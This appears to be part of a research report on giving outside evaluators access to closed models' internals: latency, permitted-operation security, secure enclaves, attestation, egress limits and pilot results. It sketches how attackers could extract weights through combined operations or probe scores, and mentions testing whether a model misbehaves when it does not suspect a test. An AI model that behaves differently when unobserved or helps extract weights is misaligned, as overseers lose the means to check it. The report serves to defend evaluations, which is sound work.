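A provider could run no outside code and still let researchers use any formula to change activations. The server would send each activation to the researcher, wait for the changed version, and then continue. The following estimate of how long this would take is based on three assumptions: a round trip over the internet takes 50 milliseconds, the answer has 500 tokens, and the server has to wait at each layer the researcher changes.

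```
one layer:   500 × 0.05 s      = 25 s
80 layers:   500 × 80 × 0.05 s = 2,000 s, about 33 minutes
```

This waiting time doesn't include the time the server takes to generate the text. More bandwidth would make little difference. A 16 KB activation takes about 0.3 milliseconds to send at 60 MB per second, so nearly all the delay comes from distance.

Other users would also wait longer. Suppose the server takes 25 milliseconds to produce the next token for every request in a batch. If it pauses for 50 milliseconds while one researcher changes one layer, each step takes 75 milliseconds, and everyone in the batch gets their text at a third of the usual speed. If it pauses at each of 80 layers, each step takes about 4 seconds. The server could set the researcher's request aside, but it would have to keep that request's intermediate results in memory and run its remaining layers separately,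 which loses much of the benefit of batching.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NDIF, which patches activations on the server, with Petals, in which volunteers each host a few layers of a large model and users change activations on their own computers. NDIF was faster at patching, but the two took about the same time for ordinary text processing.

The estimate of 2,000 seconds, however, applies only when the change depends on what the model has just computed while writing its answer. If the researcher knows the change in advance, as with a steering vector, they can send it with the request and don't have to wait. The same is true of fixing a feature at a chosen value, if the server holds the SAE. Changes to the prompt are also faster because a model processes all the tokens of a prompt together. Changing a 15-token prompt at all 80 layers would take 80 exchanges, or 4 seconds.

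AI safety researchers debating APIs for model internals disagreed about whether interventions would be slow. One said that intervention code had never noticeably slowed down vLLM for them. Another expected interventions to be very inefficient because the server would have to wait for the user's computer. Where the code runs helps to settle this disagreement, because the first researcher was describing code that runs beside the model and the second was describing code that runs on the user's computer. Latency is therefore a strong argument for making changes on the server, but fixed operations and submitted graphs both do that.

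### Would a restricted set of operations be safe?

The same researchers disagreed about security. Those who favoured fixed operations pointed to Tinker, whose provider doesn't have to worry about malicious code because it doesn't run users' code. Others thought submitted code could be safe enough if the server allowed only simple operations. Working with activations mostly takes a little arithmetic, and NNsight's engineers reportedly saw little risk that anyone could smuggle in malicious code. Those who favoured fixed operations replied that even a small programming language gives attackers more opportunities than no language at all, and that the research it makes possible might not justify the risk.

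An attacker who finds a bug in the software that reads or runs the graph might be able to escape the permitted operations and take control of a machine that holds the weights. Fixed services also process prompts, vectors and settings from outsiders, so they can have such bugs too, but their developers have less code to check.

How well a list of permitted operations protects the server depends on what the list contains. If it contains only operations such as addition and multiplication, a program has no way to open a file. By January 2026, NDIF's documentation for remote runs included a section on a "Python Module Whitelist". A module is much larger than a single operation. PyTorch, for instance, includes a function for loading saved files, and in older versions, loading a malicious file with it could run code contained in the file. A provider that permitted whole modules would have to find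 and block every such function.

Fixed calls also don't prevent attacks that use the permitted operations as intended, as a toy example shows. The example uses the earlier unembedding matrix, with the rows (1, 0) for "Francisco" and (0, 1) for "Diego", and again ignores the rescaling before it. The service doesn't reveal the matrix, but it returns logits and lets users add a vector after the last layer.

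```
final activation (4, 2):    logits 4 and 2
after adding (1, 0):        logits 5 and 2
difference:                 1 and 0
```

The difference is the first column of the matrix. Adding (0, 1) gives the second column, so the user now has the whole matrix, which neither operation alone would have revealed.

One participant in the debate warned about this kind of interaction. Each new fixed operation may be harmless by itself, but the provider has to consider it together with all the others. Five operations make 10 pairs, and 20 make 190, before counting larger combinations. A long list of fixed operations could therefore be hard to secure too. With submitted graphs, the provider can't check every combination in advance, because graphs are meant for combining operations. It would have to rely more on limiting what leaves the server.

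We can't judge from NDIF's experience how well its restrictions would protect a closed model. They are mainly meant to stop users from interfering with one another or using more than their share. Nobody has much reason to steal weights from NDIF, because anyone can download the same models elsewhere. A service for Claude or GPT would attract much more determined attackers, so its developer should have specialists try to break the system before connecting it to the model's weights.

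### Middle courses

NNsight covers 217 basic PyTorch operations, but a developer could start by permitting far fewer. Patching needs subtraction and replacement, steering needs multiplication and addition, a probe needs a dot product and the sigmoid function, and an SAE needs matrix multiplication and ReLU. A dozen operations might cover most work on the residual stream.

A graph made only of these operations would be easier to check than an ordinary program. Before running the graph, the server could determine which layers it reads and changes and how many numbers it returns. For example, the server could reject a graph that adds a vector after the last layer and saves the logits. Loops complicate this, but the server could require a fixed number of repetitions and estimate the total computation. Researchers might find such graphs frustrating, since the developers of *vllm-lens* found the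 graph approach hard to debug even with NNsight's much larger set of operations.

**Reviewing code before it runs.** If the developer runs uploaded programs, as Shevlane suggested, its staff could read each one first. This would suit the last stage of an audit, when evaluators have tested their code on an open model and want to run it once on the closed one. It would work poorly for exploratory research. If each review took one working day, a researcher whose project went through 30 versions would spend six weeks waiting. An AI reviewer could be much faster, but an attacker could practise against a similar model until they found malicious code that it missed. Either way, the code should still run on a machine with no other access to the company's network.

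**A private copy of the model.** Anthropic's internal system, Garçon, lets its researchers run any code on a model. According to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, running unrestricted code on a shared copy would be unsafe, so each user needs their own. Private copies protect users from each other, but they don't protect the weights from the users. They are also expensive. If a closed model needed 16 H100s, as Kimi K2.5 did in the test above, ten researchers working at the same time would need 160.

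**Adding operations on request.** Users have to edit the source code of *vllm-lens* to add a new kind of hook, which its developers say AI coding agents can do fairly easily. The developer of a closed model could let researchers propose similar changes to its service. A researcher would write the operation and test it on an open model, and the company's staff would review it and add it to the service. The first researcher would have to wait, but everyone could then use the operation without another review. The company would still decide what to accept, so an auditor might need someone to appeal to if it refused.

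For academics working remotely on a closed model, a fixed set of operations, with more added on request, seems the best place to start. Reading activations and adding to them at any layer would support probes, steering and patching, and existing software can do both for many users at once. The developer could also let researchers run a whole grid of patches in one request, since that experiment is so common. Short graphs would be worth adding if researchers kept asking for changes that depend on what the model has just computed, because fixed operations handle those badly.

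Evaluators who work inside a company should be the first outsiders who can run their own code, because they have the strongest need to try things that the developer didn't plan for. METR's team at Anthropic already uses the company's hardware and internal tools, so the company has presumably vetted its members and can monitor what they do. The team has only six people, so private copies of the model would cost much less than for a public service.

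## Can the interface run without exposing the weights?

Even with a small, fixed interface, the developer has to trust that outsiders can't use it to extract the weights, and the outsiders have to trust that the server ran the right model and that nobody at the company read their test questions. Secure enclaves replace part of this trust with hardware checks. One pilot has run a closed model in an enclave and another has read an open-weight model's activations in one, but no published pilot has read a closed model's activations in an enclave.

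### Enclaves and attestation

A secure enclave, also known as a trusted execution environment, is a sealed part of a computer whose memory not even the machine's owner can read. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains that when the enclave starts, the processor creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave keeps in memory. The processor destroys the key when the enclave stops, so a technician who copied the memory would get only scrambled data. Ordinary processors have had enclaves for about a decade. Large language models run on graphics processors (GPUs), and NVIDIA extended enclaves to those in 2023, according to *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024).

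Encryption hides the data but doesn't tell a distant user which program is handling it. Attestation does, in four steps:

1. **The machine measures its software.** As it starts up, each layer of software computes a hash of the next one before handing over control. A hash is a short number computed from a file, and changing a single character of the file changes the hash.
2. **The chip signs the hashes.** It uses a private key derived from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into it. The manufacturer publishes certificates, so anyone can check that the signature came from a genuine chip.
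3. **The user checks the report.** They compare the hashes with those of the software they agreed to. They also send a random number beforehand, which has to appear in the report, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
4. **The user sends the data.** The report includes a public key that the enclave created at startup. Data encrypted with this key is readable only inside that enclave.

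With invented and much shortened hashes, a report might look like this:

```
layer                   expected    reported
operating system        7f3a        7f3a
model server            c21e        c21e
instrumentation code    90b4        55d0
```

If someone has changed the instrumentation code, neither side should send anything. For a GPU enclave, NVIDIA describes a service that checks the evidence from the main processor and the GPU together. If the check passes, the developer can release the key that decrypts its model. This usually happens once, at startup, so it doesn't slow down later requests.

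A hash is useful only to someone who knows which software produces it. Trask, Messing and colleagues therefore want public source code that always compiles to exactly the same file. Anyone can then rebuild the software and compute the expected hash, and one person who finds a mismatch can expose a substitution. Secret code needs a different method, because the processor has to start from unencrypted code. *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, suggests starting with a minimal program that fetches the rest in encrypted form.

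Attestation shows which program is running, but not that the program is harmless. If the approved software allows remote logins, for example, an administrator could log in and change the code after the chip has signed the report. Users must also trust the chip's manufacturer, because the lowest layers of its software are secret. Trask, Messing and colleagues say breaking the guarantees would take collusion between the manufacturer and the cloud provider, or a leak of the chip's secrets. Past enclaves have also had security flaws, and ANSSI concludes that the technology can't secure a whole system on its own.

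An auditor also needs to know that the weights in the enclave are the ones customers use. The enclave can hash the weights, which lets an auditor confirm that two tests used the same model. But the auditor can't compare that hash with the public service's unless the service reports one too. *Attestable Audits* (2025) addresses this by publishing signed benchmark results in a public registry, where users can check whether the model they are using passed. Developers would presumably have to serve customers from enclaves as well. Anthropic has published design principles for such a service, but these don't commit it to running one.

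### An evaluation from start to finish

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML 2026, combines an enclave with an Evaluation Instrumentation Interface and an egress pipeline. The interface is a standard layer that gives evaluators signals from inside the model without giving them the weights. The pipeline limits what leaves the enclave.

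Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, proposes a similar architecture in a whitepaper. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) lists the architecture's operations as activation capture, steering, input gradients and expert-routing analysis. Expert-routing analysis applies to models that have many alternative feed-forward parts, called experts, in a layer and use only a few for each token. It lets the evaluator see which experts the model used.

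Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a closed model behaves worse when it doesn't suspect a test. Under such a design, the evaluation could go as follows:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on the software, and both check the enclave's attestation report.
2. The developer sends the encrypted weights and releases the key to the enclave.
3. The evaluator sends 1,000 test conversations, a scoring program, and two sets of prompts, one that mentions tests and one that doesn't. The developer can't read any of them.
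4. The instrumentation layer captures activations on the two sets of prompts and computes a contrastive steering vector from them.
5. The model runs the 1,000 conversations unsteered, then with the vector subtracted, then with a random vector of the same length as a control.
6. The scoring program counts how often the model misbehaved in each condition.
7. The egress pipeline releases three percentages and a signed record of what ran. The enclave then shuts down and deletes everything else.

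The captured activations could all stay inside, while the results would fit in a few hundred bytes.

Input gradients could show, for example, which words in a prompt mattered most to the model's refusal. One number per word would often be enough, so the full gradient could stay in the enclave too. However, input gradients alone wouldn't support attribution patching or attribution graphs.

### What should leave the enclave?

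A limit on data volume protects well against wholesale copying. The weights of a 744-billion-parameter model take up 744 GB at one byte each. If no more than 10 MB could leave each day, copying them would take about 200 years:

```
744 GB ÷ 10 MB per day = 74,400 days ≈ 204 years
```

But evaluators can learn valuable information from very little data. One raw activation reveals the width of the residual stream, and McCann-Sayles and Verma note that developers can regard even the size of the weights as highly sensitive. Probe scores are small too, but an evaluator who collects enough of them on the same activation can reconstruct it. The pipeline therefore has to check the type of each output and its relation to earlier requests, as well as its size in bytes.

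The evaluator's need for secrecy makes this harder. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that both sides need confidentiality and that existing arrangements protect evaluators particularly badly. If the developer's staff review all the data before releasing it, they may learn what the evaluator was looking for, and the company could train the next model to pass the evaluation. Without that review, the developer would be releasing data about its model that it has never seen.

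A rule agreed in advance could largely resolve this. For instance, the egress pipeline could release any result made up of at most 100 percentages, each averaged over at least 200 conversations. The developer wouldn't need to see the conversations. Such a rule would suit an audit with a planned analysis much better than exploratory research, where researchers want to see individual activations before deciding what to measure.

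The ICML paper describes three deployment arrangements that distribute trust differently, to encourage more developers to take part. Much of that trust concerns the host. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, an account of an earlier pilot by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, notes that either party or an outside company could host the enclave. If the developer hosts it, the weights never leave the developer's infrastructure, but a flaw in the hardware could expose the evaluator's tests. If the evaluator hosts it, the same flaw could expose the weights, which are worth far more. With an outside host, neither party has access to the machine, but both must trust another organisation. Developers will therefore probably be most willing to host the enclave themselves.

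The paper describes the underlying enclave technology as ready for production, and the instrumentation layer as a concrete design that still needs to be implemented and empirically validated. It proposes a pilot facility with a limited scope.

### The pilots

Three pilots have tried parts of such a system.

| Pilot | Model | Closed model? | Internals read? | Secret tests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMined, UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, 2024 | GPT-2 | No | No | No |
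| Pour Demain and Tinfoil, June 2026 | GLM-5.1 | No | Yes | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind, OpenMined, AVERI, MLCommons and Singapore's AI Safety Institute, August 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Yes | No | Yes |

OpenMined is a nonprofit that develops PySyft, software that lets organisations compute on data they don't share with each other. In 2024, it ran a trial with staff from Anthropic and the UK institute. The trial used GPT-2 in place of a closed Claude model, and five rows from CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, in place of the institute's confidential tests. The enclave ran on an H100 in Microsoft's cloud.

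Each organisation also uploaded a mock version of its asset, with the same format but made-up contents. A researcher could write and test the evaluation code on the mock versions before submitting it. Both organisations then reviewed and approved the code, and the enclave ran it on the real assets. The code only had GPT-2 generate text. For a test of internals, a small open-weight model could probably serve as the mock version.

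The choice of GPT-2, an old public model, mattered less because the aim was to find out how two organisations could agree on a computation. With everyone on the same call, writing, approving and running the evaluation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Transferring the assets, running the model and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, or about 4%. The researcher could see GPT-2's whole architecture, whereas the developer of a closed model would want to hide its own. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues suggest that NNsight's recorded programs could help, since a researcher could propose a computation without seeing all the code that runs the model.

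The trial closest to an internals API used GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion parameters. Pour Demain ran it on eight H200 GPUs, the successors to the H100, with *vllm-lens*, the UK institute's plug-in for reading activations and steering the model. Tinfoil, which builds enclave software, supplied the platform. McCann-Sayles and Verma report that the trial also demonstrated the access controls from Pour Demain's whitepaper.

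The trial shows that existing interpretability software can run in an enclave on a very large model. Anyone can download GLM-5.1, so the trial doesn't show how well the access controls would protect secret weights from theft. McCann-Sayles and Verma report running times but no findings about the model's safety.

**Gemini with secret prompts.** On 27 August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced that outsiders had tested a closed Google model in an enclave. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, from the lightest and cheapest line in the Gemini family. AVERI used prompts that no model had processed before, taken from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons. The prompts covered subjects such as hate speech, self-harm and cyberattacks. Singapore's institute used its own secret prompts about harmful content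 in the Singaporean context.

Google wanted to show that evaluators could keep their questions secret, because a developer that sees the questions might train on them, even by accident. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google couldn't see the prompts or responses, and the evaluators couldn't see the weights. AVERI's staff decrypted the responses and scored them. No published account describes the evaluators reading activations, steering the model or computing gradients.

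Google could let the answers leave the enclave unread because they were ordinary text, which any customer can get from Gemini. Letting activations out unread would be a much larger risk. The pilot is therefore good evidence that a developer will put a closed model into an enclave for outside testing, but little evidence about how to control the release of internals.

Trask, Messing and colleagues also proposed a way to check code that one party wants to hide. The enclave allows the hidden parts to call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. A model's secret design might consist of thousands of additions and multiplications, but each operation is public knowledge and can't reveal the evaluator's prompts. The check resembles NDIF's list of permitted operations, but it protects the evaluator from the developer.

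The approach proved too difficult to apply fully to Gemini. Parts of Google's code used its own implementations instead of open-source functions, and replacing them would have taken too much engineering. AVERI knew this and accepted the arrangement. Google was also the cloud provider, its services signed and verified the attestation report, and outsiders couldn't reproduce the builds of the enclave's operating system. AVERI therefore relied partly on Google's own services to protect its prompts from Google. That may be fine for a benchmark, but an auditor who suspected a developer of cheating would need an independent party to verify the report.

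The pilot's hardware revealed something about Gemini's size. The pilot ran on a single GPU with 80 GB of memory, so at two bytes per parameter, the model can have at most about 40 billion parameters, unless some of them were kept in the computer's main memory.

*Double Blind Evals* also says that many evaluators get direct access to weights for some high-stakes work, including probing activations and steering, but it names no examples. It says such access tends to go only to evaluators with close ties to the developer, such as those working as its employees, so the claim is weak evidence that independent evaluators have had it.

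### How much slower is it?

McCann-Sayles and Verma report that the enclave slowed GLM-5.1 by 33% to 38% when *vllm-lens* was attached, compared with 5% to 7% for ordinary text generation. In their more detailed results, the slowdown for GLM-5.1 is 33.4%. The 38.3% figure and the times below seem to come from another model, which they don't name. Their company supplied the platform, so they have an interest in reporting a small slowdown.

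| Set-up | Without enclave | With enclave | Slowdown | Slowdown for GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM with CUDA Graphs | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| vLLM without CUDA Graphs | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% | Not stated |
| vLLM without CUDA Graphs, with *vllm-lens* | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% | 33.4% |

To generate a token, a GPU carries out hundreds of operations, and the CPU normally sends the instruction for each one separately. To save time, vLLM records the whole sequence once as a CUDA Graph, then replays it with a single instruction per token. But the plug-in *vllm-lens* copies out activations with Python code that runs on the CPU between operations. A replay skips this code, so *vllm-lens* has to turn CUDA Graphs off.

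This costs more in an enclave because of where the encryption happens. The GPU computes at nearly full speed, but all communication between it and the main processor has to be encrypted. Suppose this adds 5 microseconds to every instruction, and each token takes 400 operations:

```
with a recording:       1 × 5 µs   = 5 µs per token
without a recording:    400 × 5 µs = 2,000 µs per token
```

Over a 500-token answer, the delay grows from 2.5 milliseconds to 1 second. In the measurements, the enclave added 0.05 seconds with recordings and 0.53 seconds without them. Attaching *vllm-lens* in the enclave then added another 0.05 seconds. Most of the extra slowdown therefore comes from switching off the recordings, and very little from the plug-in's own work.

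The percentages leave out a larger cost, because both sides of each comparison use the same settings. A researcher would want to know how much slower an instrumented model in an enclave is than an ordinary one outside it:

```
losing the recordings and adding vllm-lens:    1.567 ÷ 0.445 ≈ 3.5 times as long
adding the enclave:                            2.168 ÷ 1.567 ≈ 1.4 times as long
together:                                      2.168 ÷ 0.445 ≈ 4.9 times as long
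```

In its developers' test, the *vllm-lens* plug-in caused a slowdown of only about 20% without an enclave. The test generated 1,000 answers, and when many answers are in progress at once, the GPU spends more time computing for each instruction it receives. The Tinfoil measurements may have used far fewer requests at a time, so the slowdown for a heavily used service could be much smaller than 4.9 times.

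The slowdown should also be smaller when researchers read activations on existing text. The model processes all the tokens of a prompt together, so a 1,000-token prompt might need about as many instructions as one generated token. A researcher who fits a probe to 5,000 labelled statements would hardly notice the difference. The slowdown matters more in steering experiments, where the model has to write long answers.

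McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest switching off the recordings only for the layers that the researcher wants to read. If the example's 400 operations were spread evenly over 80 layers, each layer would have five. Reading one layer would then take two recordings, for the layers before and after it, plus five separate instructions, or 7 instead of 400. Nobody has yet built this for *vllm-lens*. A provider with fixed operations might even include the operation in the recording, since copying an activation or adding a vector is an ordinary GPU operation.

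OpenMined, on a page for a November 2026 event, calls these the first public measurements of their kind and says that the obstacle to deep audits is no longer "physics or economics". The first claim needs qualifying, because *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* had already measured language models in enclaves in 2024, though not in an interpretability trial. The second is reasonable for a typical audit, since a test that takes one hour on an ordinary server would take about five at the worst rate above, and an evaluator can wait that long.

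### The remaining obstacles

Model size is the main technical obstacle. Eight H200s together have about 1.1 TB of memory. GLM-5.1 would need 1.5 TB at two bytes per parameter, so Pour Demain presumably ran a version that used about one byte. A model with two trillion parameters wouldn't fit even at one byte each. The developer would have to spread it over several machines, each with its own attestation report, and encrypt the connections between them. Trask, Messing and colleagues describe this as the next milestone. With larger clusters, the timing of messages between GPUs might also reveal something about the model. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues say this problem still needs research.

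Developers also use different chips. Google's own AI processors, called TPUs, didn't yet support enclaves in late 2025, according to elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*. Anthropic runs Claude on TPUs, Amazon's chips and NVIDIA's GPUs. A developer can move a model to NVIDIA hardware for an evaluation, as Google did with Gemini, but this takes engineering work, and the auditor would be testing a slightly different system from the one customers use.

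Trask, Messing and colleagues consider legal agreements and code review a bigger bottleneck than computing costs. Google's security, legal and engineering staff all had to work on the Gemini pilot. A contract for access to internals would also have to settle questions that the pilot could leave aside, such as who owns a probe trained on a closed model's activations and whether the evaluator may publish which layer it reads. *A Blueprint for a Secure EU AI Audit Ecosystem* proposes legal protection for developers' intellectual property and a body that certifies auditors. The EU would make audits mandatory once voluntary pilots had shown that audits were feasible. OpenMined wants to start with a European pilot with an evaluator, a governance organisation and a frontier developer, but hasn't named a developer.

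Code review will take longest if every experiment needs its own approval. The 28 minutes in the 2024 trial covered one simple evaluation of a public model. At that rate, an evaluator who tried 30 versions would spend 14 hours on calls with the developer. A standard instrumentation layer could avoid most of that time. The two sides would review its code once and record its hash, and the evaluator could then change the prompts, layers and steering vectors without further approval, as long as the results stayed within the egress limits.
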